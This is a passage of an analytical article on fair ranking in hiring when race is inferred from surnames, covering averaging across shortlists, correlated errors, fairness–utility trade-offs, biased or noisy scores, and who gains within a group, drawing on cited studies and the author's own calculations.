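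A lottery between lists adds luck that better software can reduce, and can eliminate when everyone's group is on record. In *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022) draw rankings at random so that every one meets the limits, which they note matters when the limits are a legal or strict requirement. Software can't remove the uncertainty about who belongs to which group. Lotteries affect the 2021 method less, because rounding affects only a few people on the shortlist.

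### What many shortlists repair

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) makes the usual case for judging fairness over many lists. If a platform draws a series of rankings independently from a fair distribution, the properties of the series approach those of the distribution. Similarly, the average number of Black candidates per shortlist approaches the expected number as the number of shortlists grows. Over 100 shortlists, each with 100 different people who each have a 25% chance of being Black, that average will usually be between 24.2 and 25.8 (own calculation).

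About five of those 100 shortlists will still have fewer than 17 or more than 33 Black candidates. An employer with one vacancy sees only one shortlist, so it gains nothing from the other 99. Applicants may not gain either, because an extra place on a shortlist for warehouse work doesn't make up for a lost place on a shortlist for lawyers.

Averaging across shortlists also requires different people on each one. If the same 100 candidates appear on shortlists for 50 similar jobs, and 18 of them are Black instead of 25, all 50 shortlists have the same shortfall. Partial overlap also prevents much of the averaging. If any two of the 100 shortlists share half their members, the average count will usually be within six of 25 instead of within one (own calculation).

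Gorantla and colleagues describe several companies that use one recruitment system to hire for similar jobs from a common pool. With a fixed ranking, every company sees the same list. Their method randomizes which group is at each position, but always takes the best candidates from each group in order. With a quota of exactly 25 per group, it would choose the same 100 people every time and change only their order. Errors in inferred race would average out only if the platform also varied the people, which would mean sometimes choosing a weaker candidate over a stronger one.

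### When errors move together

All these ranges assume that candidates' races are independent given their probabilities. Mehrotra and Vishnoi warn that their guarantees may fail when errors are not random and independent. A single job advertisement can cause such errors by attracting a pool of applicants for whom a surname table is wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the platform gives everyone on a shortlist a 25% chance of being Black. That figure is right on average across jobs, but the true chance varies from job to job with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The variance of the count then has two parts:

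variance = n × (0.25 × 0.75 − 0.05²) + n² × 0.05²

The variance has two parts, one from ordinary chance and one from the shared error. On a shortlist of 100 they are 18.5 and 25, so a fairly small shared error more than doubles the variance. The part from the shared error grows with the square of the list's length, so choosing more people doesn't help (own calculation).

| Places | Target | Usual range, independent errors | Usual range, shared error |
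|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 17–33 | 12–38 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 223–277 | 148–352 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,415–2,585 | 1,516–3,484 |

With 10,000 places, the shared error is large enough to violate even the loose bound in the 2021 theorem. Under that bound, the chance that any group misses its target by more than 836 places is at most 5%. But if the shared error follows a bell curve, one group alone will miss by that much about 10% of the time (own calculation).

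Averaging over jobs still helps if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low from one job to the next. It doesn't help if they are wrong in the same direction in every pool, for example because a surname table always overstates how many of the platform's users are Black.

### Uses that can live with an average

Measurement is the clearest case, since an audit needs only group averages. Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn handles the remaining uncertainty. Its system redraws the data at random, typically 1,000 times, to see how much each group's result varies, and it reports a disparity only if the groups' ranges don't overlap. One of its tests compares people in neighbouring positions of a ranking. With six racial categories, the test would need enough examples of 15 different pairings, so the team merged the categories into two, which shows that even an audit on LinkedIn's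 scale can run short of data. Redrawing also can't reveal an error shared by all the records.

Legal questions aside, large mailings can also rely on an average. If a recruiter invites 10,000 people to a careers fair, the number invited from each group will miss its target by about 3% of that target, provided the errors are independent. Image search is less certain. One unbalanced page of results does little harm to a user who sees many pages, but a search engine may show the same page to everyone who types the same words, so its errors repeat instead of cancelling out.

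A promise that holds only on average does not suit an employer filling one post, a school admitting one class, or any rule that sets a minimum for each list. Suppose a contract requires at least 20 people from every group on each shortlist of 100, and the expected number from each group is equal. If names gave no information about race, more than a third of shortlists would miss the minimum for at least one group. If each person had a 90% chance of belonging to the intended group, about 2% of shortlists would miss it (own calculation).

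## What balance costs, and which candidates it favours

A platform that accepts some uncertainty about each shortlist still has to decide whether balance is worth a lower total score. The best-known figures come from the surname experiment, in which the methods lost up to a third of that score. The loss depends heavily on the target, on how well surnames predict race and on whether the scores are accurate.

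### The surname experiment

Mehrotra and Celis drew 1,000 surnames from the census list, with common names more likely to be drawn. For each name, they drew a race according to the racial shares the census reports for that name, and then an income from Census Bureau figures for families of that race. The income served as the candidate's utility. It averaged $118,421 for Asian families, $100,169 for white, $71,565 for Hispanic and $70,504 for Black families. Each method received the surnames and incomes but not the races, and chose 100 people with a target of 25 from each group.

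The pool was twice as large as in two of the other simulations, to make sure it held at least 25 people of each race. If pools of 500 people had been drawn to match the US adult population, more than a third would have had too few Asian candidates for any method to succeed (own calculation).

| Method | Best average fairness score | Average gap between largest and smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-count method | 0.89 | 11 points |
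| Expected-count method, using only each label's average reliability | 0.84 | 16 points |
| Most-likely labels, fixed limits | 0.79 | 21 points |
| Most-likely labels, penalty for missing the target | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Utility alone | 0.28 | 72 points |

Each score is an average over 100 trials, so chance would move it by only about half a point on the last column's scale (own calculation). The differences between the methods stayed roughly the same when the shortlist had as few as 20 places.

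### Reading a trade-off curve

A method's best fairness score does not show how much utility was lost to reach it. To show both, Mehrotra and Celis ran each method many times, tightening the limits from none at α = 0 to full balance at α = 1, and plotted the average utility ratio against the average fairness score. The points for each method form its trade-off curve.

The next table gives five points on such a curve for the opening example's pool of 1,000 applicants, assuming that the platform knows everyone's race and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group (own calculation).

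| α | Most places one group may take | White | Asian | Fairness score | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 68 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 55 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.996 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.980 |
| 0.96 | 28 | 28 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.934 |

As fairness increases, utility falls slowly at first and then faster. Raising the fairness score from 0.37 to 0.70 lowers utility by 2%, and raising it from 0.70 to 1 lowers it by almost another 5%. The first white applicants to lose their places are close to the cutoff, and the people who replace them score almost as well. The last few places have to go to Asian applicants, and because there are only 52 in the pool, the platform accepts scores as low as 0.52.

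One curve lies above another if it keeps more utility at the same fairness score. Comparing two methods at the same α can be misleading. In the earlier two-type pool, balancing by label at full strength keeps 99.1% of the utility and the expected-count method keeps 98.4%. But balancing by label lowers the fairness score from 0.80 to 0.66, while the expected-count method reaches equal expected numbers. Choosing on candidates' scores alone would have given a fairness score of 0.80 without losing any utility (own calculation).

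In the surname experiment, the expected-count method had the highest curve at every level of fairness that the other methods reached. Mehrotra and Vishnoi report that their ranking method's trade-off was similar to or better than those of the alternatives they tested, including the 2021 method.

In one exception, the penalty method kept more utility than the expected-count method at some levels of balance. This happened when Mehrotra and Celis measured balance by "selection lift", which under equal representation is the smallest group's share divided by the largest group's. They suggest this is because limits on each group's size are a clumsy way to control a ratio. For example, a shortlist of 100 people split 40, 20, 20 and 20 among four groups has a ratio of one half. To guarantee that ratio with a single upper limit, a platform would have to cap every group at 28, which rules out this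 shortlist even if it has the best scores (own calculation). Combining several sets of upper and lower limits should fix this, but the platform would have to solve the selection problem once for each set.

### Where the lost third comes from

Mehrotra and Celis attribute the loss of up to 33% to the difference between the two kinds of shortlist. Some groups get only about 7% of the places when candidates are chosen on income alone, and nearly four times as many under equal representation.

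That explanation seems incomplete, because a platform with perfect records would face the same distance and lose less. Suppose incomes in each group follow an exponential distribution, in which higher incomes become steadily rarer, with the averages given above. Choosing on income alone then gives about 79 white, 8 Asian, 7 Hispanic and 6 Black candidates, with a fairness score of about 0.27, close to the 0.28 in the experiment. If the platform knew everyone's race and took the best 25 from each group, it would lose about 19% of the utility. The census table groups all families with more than $200,000 together, and counting each of them as having $200,000 reduces the loss to only about 8% (own calculations).

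Much of the rest probably comes from relying on surnames. A platform that fills 50 places with Hispanic and Asian candidates needs about 25 Black people among the other 50, so those 50 must average around a 50% chance of being Black. For someone named Smith, the chance is only 23%. Few surnames are associated strongly enough with Black Americans, so the platform has to take most of the people who have those surnames, including many with low incomes.

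The target matters even more than the method. Mehrotra and Celis report that with a proportional target on the same data, choosing on utility alone already scored above 0.9 for fairness, so there was little left to correct and little utility to lose. But their fairness score understates the imbalance here, because it multiplies the gap by the smallest group's target share. The list of 79, 8, 7 and 6 scores about 0.94 against a proportional target, even though it has 6 Black candidates instead of 12 (own calculation).

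### How far to trust the result

The simulation favours the expected-count method because the simulated surname probabilities were calibrated by construction. The other methods did worse only because they discarded some of that information. With real applicants, the probabilities may be wrong, as they were for the chess players.

The test was also harder than it had to be because those probabilities ignored income. This could explain most of the avoidable shortfall. For example, a shortlist might have 25 Hispanic and 25 Asian candidates whose names make their race clear, and 50 people whose names are equally common among Black and white applicants. Chance alone would lower its average fairness score to about 0.94. But with exponentially distributed incomes, a white family is about 1.5 times as likely as a Black family to have an income above $100,000. If all 50 people are above that level,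 about 20 will be Black and 30 white, and the average score falls to about 0.89. A lower income cutoff would leave a smaller gap (own calculation).

So 0.89 is probably close to the best that surnames allow. More accurate probabilities might add a few points, but closing the rest of the gap would require better evidence of each person's race.

The incomes are a weaker part of the design. They are for whole families, headed by people of any age from 15 up, so they include spouses' earnings and pensions. They also depend only on race, so a Black candidate named Washington has the same expected income as one named Smith. In real data, errors in inferred race are often correlated with income. The ranking of the methods would probably stay the same in a more realistic test, but the 33% shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much an employer would lose by requiring balance.

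### When the scores are biased

The utility ratio is calculated as if the scores were accurate. If they understate what some candidates can do, a balanced shortlist may even be better than one chosen on scores alone. Previous salary is an obvious possible source of this error, since an applicant whom past employers underpaid because of race would get a low score when applying for the next job.

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this happens in a simple model. A committee picks a few finalists from a majority and a minority group. True potential follows the same power law in both groups, with a few people far outperforming the rest. The chance that someone's potential is at least t is t^(−(1+δ)), for t of 1 or more. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides every minority candidate's potential by a bias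 factor β. Under the Rooney Rule, if all the finalists come from the majority, the committee must replace the weakest of them with the best minority candidate.

The swap may or may not help, because the committee's low opinion of the minority candidate comes partly from bias and partly from real information. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an exact condition for the swap to raise expected potential, which depends on the bias, the relative size of the groups, the number of finalists and δ. By their formula, with two finalists, δ = 1 and equally large groups, the swap helps only if β is above about 1.85, meaning the committee sees little more than half of a minority candidate's potential. With half as many minority applicants as majority ones, β has to be above about 2.9 (own calculations).

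With too few minority applicants, no amount of bias is enough. If there are r minority applicants for every majority applicant and the committee picks two finalists, the rule can raise expected potential only if (own calculation from their formula):

r^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1+δ)

At δ = 1 that means more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. When the bias is extreme, the committee's rejection carries almost no information, so the swap helps only if the best minority candidate is on average better than the second-best majority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that adding a finalist can turn the rule from harmful to helpful but not the other way round.

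Their theorem covers short lists with a minimum of one place, whereas the opening example has 25 places for each of four groups. The next table gives a rough answer for that example. It assumes that true quality is unrelated to race, and that the scores are biased between groups but rank the members of each group correctly. Each figure is the total true quality of the 100 people selected, as a share of the best possible total (own calculation).

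| Shortlist | Quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Quality follows a power law, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 100 applicants | 100% | 100% |
| Best 100, with Black applicants shut out by bias | 99% | 94% |
| Best 100 white applicants | 98% | 83% |
| Best 25 from each group | 93% | 89% |

If quality is spread evenly, excluding whole groups lowers the list's quality very little, because there is always another candidate who is almost as good. Selecting equal numbers from each group then gives lower quality than even an all-white list. If quality follows a power law, excluding a group removes several exceptional candidates. Selecting equal numbers then gives much higher quality than an all-white list, but still lower quality than a list that excludes only Black applicants.

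In both columns, the best list is close to proportional, which again supports about 12 places for Black candidates rather than 25. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) describes a related result for one affected group, where a suitable minimum number of places brings true quality close to the best possible. A minimum well above that number would start to lower true quality.

A platform might also care about what evaluators learn. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) extends the same model to a panel that sees the true quality of the people it chose and then updates its beliefs. A panel that never picks anyone from a group gets no such evidence about that group, so a rule that lowers quality somewhat in the first round could make up for the loss in later rounds. This depends on someone measuring how well the selected candidates turned out, and a platform that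 only supplies shortlists may never see those results.

### When the scores are noisier for one group

Scores can also be misleading even when they are unbiased on average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) studies scores that equal true quality plus random noise, with more noise for one group. The noise could be greater for that group if an evaluator has seen few candidates from it.

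Suppose two groups of equal size have the same distribution of true quality, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores measure quality exactly in the first group, but in the second they include noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. A selector takes the top 10%.

| Selector | Share of first group chosen | Share of second group chosen | Average true quality of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
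| Ranks everyone by score | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.39 |
| Takes 10% of each group | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Discounts noisy scores correctly | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.53 |

Ranking by score favours the group with noisy scores, because noise produces more very high scores, many of them flukes. Selecting both groups at equal rates corrects part of this error and raises average quality by about 8%. A selector who knows how noisy the scores are can raise quality slightly more, but then favours the group with exact scores.

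Emelianov and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever the groups differ only in noise. A rule that equalises selection rates never lowers quality compared with a selector who ignores group membership. It never improves on a selector who knows the noise levels and uses them, though they show that any loss of quality is limited. They advise anyone considering such a rule to find out first which kind of selector is making the decisions.

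The result is about selection rates, so it too supports proportional rather than equal representation. Equalising those rates doesn't necessarily help a minority. If the minority's scores are the noisy ones and the platform ranks everyone by score, equalising the rates takes places away from minority candidates.

### From the shortlist to the job

A shortlist matters to an employer only if it affects who gets hired. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) used data on about 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies to simulate what would have happened if an algorithm had shortlisted equal numbers of men and women and a hiring manager had then picked the best candidates without regard to gender.

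In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants on average, 50% of the balanced shortlist and 41% of finalists. About half the gain therefore disappeared between the shortlist and the final stage, although the simulated managers had no bias against women. In engineering and technical jobs, women's share of finalists was only 36%.

The gain shrinks because a balanced shortlist has a lower cutoff for women. If the manager values the same qualities that the algorithm scores, the women who got in below the men's cutoff will also tend to rank low with the manager. If the manager's ranking matches the algorithm's exactly, balancing the shortlist doesn't change who is hired. Women get half the jobs if the manager's opinion is unrelated to the algorithm's score. The average correlation between managers' opinions and the algorithm's scores was 0.43. It was higher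 in finance (0.49) than in legal and public relations work (0.35), perhaps because technical skills are easier to judge from a résumé than social ones.

For the same reason, the loss from balance is smaller than the utility ratio suggests when managers and algorithms disagree, and balance is less useful when they agree. Suppose the employer in the opening example wants to hire five people and ranks candidates exactly as the platform does. The five best applicants are on the shortlist with or without balance, so balancing it doesn't change who is hired. The 15% or 30% drop in total score comes entirely from candidates the employer would not have hired.

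Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore recommend a screening algorithm that picks candidates who meet the manager's standards but whom the manager would probably overlook. In their simulations, this raised the share of women among finalists much more than the usual fairness constraints did, with little loss of quality. Their model also predicts better hires when the algorithm and manager use different evidence, because the algorithm's assessment then adds information that the manager's doesn't.

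These are simulations built on estimated scores, and the model of managers' decisions was only moderately accurate. There is little evidence from working systems. LinkedIn's analysis of its own gender re-ranking, which Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite, left it unclear whether more balanced search results led recruiters to contact more women. Earlier laboratory studies found that the effect varied between types of job. Mehrotra and Celis add that a recruiter may deliberately reject minority candidates from a balanced list.

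Inferring race from names creates a further difficulty. The Black applicants whom the method moves up most are those whose surnames suggest they are Black, and an employer that discriminates by name is most likely to pass over these same people.

### Who gains within a group

Under the expected-count method, a candidate's bonus depends on their surname, so two equally qualified Black applicants with different surnames can receive very different bonuses.

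Suppose a pool of 1,000 applicants has 180 Black and 820 white members, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. One hundred applicants have telling surnames, which give each of them a 90% chance of being Black. The other 900 each have a 10% chance, so each set contains half of the Black applicants. The platform wants a shortlist of 50 Black and 50 white candidates, and the expected-count method achieves this by choosing 50 people from each set. The table shows the expected number of places (own calculation).

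| Applicants | Number | Scores alone | Expected-count method | If race were on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, telling surname | 90 | 9 | 45 | 25 |
| Black, other surname | 90 | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| White, telling surname | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| White, other surname | 810 | 81 | 45 | 49 |

The shortlist is balanced, but half of the Black applicants are worse off than if the platform had ignored race. Their chance of a place falls from 10% to under 6%, while the chance for Black applicants whose surnames suggest their race rises to 50%.

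The method adds about 56 points multiplied by the applicant's probability of being Black, then selects everyone who reaches 100. A telling surname, meaning one that suggests the applicant is Black, adds 50 points, and any other surname adds about 5.6. Suppose two Black applicants both score 92, but only one has a telling surname. Both would get a place on scores alone, where the cutoff is 90. With the bonus, the one with the telling surname reaches 142 and gets a place, while the other reaches 97.6 and does not. A white applicant with a telling surname and a score of 55 reaches 105 and also gets a place.

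Balancing a shortlist also sacrifices more utility when race is inferred from surnames instead of taken from records. In this pool, the expected-count method loses 9.4% of the utility, compared with 3.7% if the platform knew everyone's race, because it has to go further down the ranking to find candidates whose surnames strongly indicate their race (own calculations). Balancing by each candidate's most likely race would not reduce the loss, because it would give the same shortlist here.

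*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) found the same pattern in algorithms that use gender during training but not when they make decisions. In a simulated example, women had longer hair and less work experience than men on average. To equalise hiring rates, the algorithm learned to favour long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some long-haired men with less experience.

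They then ran a test on real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to imitate bias. The remaining information predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The fairness constraint still turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of these were women whose applications looked more like men's. In the surname example, about four of the 40 people with uninformative surnames who lose their places are Black, a similar proportion (own calculation).

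With gender on record, Lipton and colleagues could set a separate cutoff for each group. This never put a weaker woman ahead of a stronger one, and it could nearly equalise admission rates while lowering accuracy by less than 1% compared with the other method. A platform that has only surnames can't guarantee that stronger members of a group stay ahead of weaker ones, because it can't tell which of the people it moves down belong to the group it wants to help.

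Using addresses as well as names changes which candidates are favoured, but Black candidates are still treated unequally. A Smith in the mostly Black neighbourhood described earlier has an 85% chance of being Black, and one in the mostly white neighbourhood has a 9% chance. If a 20-point bonus for Black candidates is multiplied by that chance, the first gets 17 points and the second less than two, even if both are Black. This may appeal to someone who thinks the bonus should go to people from segregated neighbourhoods, but probably not to someone who wants to compensate for discrimination at work, since a Black applicant from a mostly white area may have faced just as much of it.

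A larger bonus for some surnames can be defended similarly. If evaluators mark people down because their names sound Black, an applicant named Washington has lost points that an applicant named Smith has not, and the larger bonus is fair compensation. But the platform sets its bonus to reach 25 places per group, not to match that penalty, so the two would be equal only by coincidence. In the example above, a surname that strongly indicates race is worth 50 points even though scores are unrelated to names.

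Rewarding a proxy also gives people a reason to change it. In the admissions data, the fairness constraint worked partly by favouring subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that such incentives can worsen the imbalance the method is meant to correct, because they reward women for staying out of fields with few women. Surnames are harder to change than subfields, but an applicant with two surnames could choose which to put on the form.
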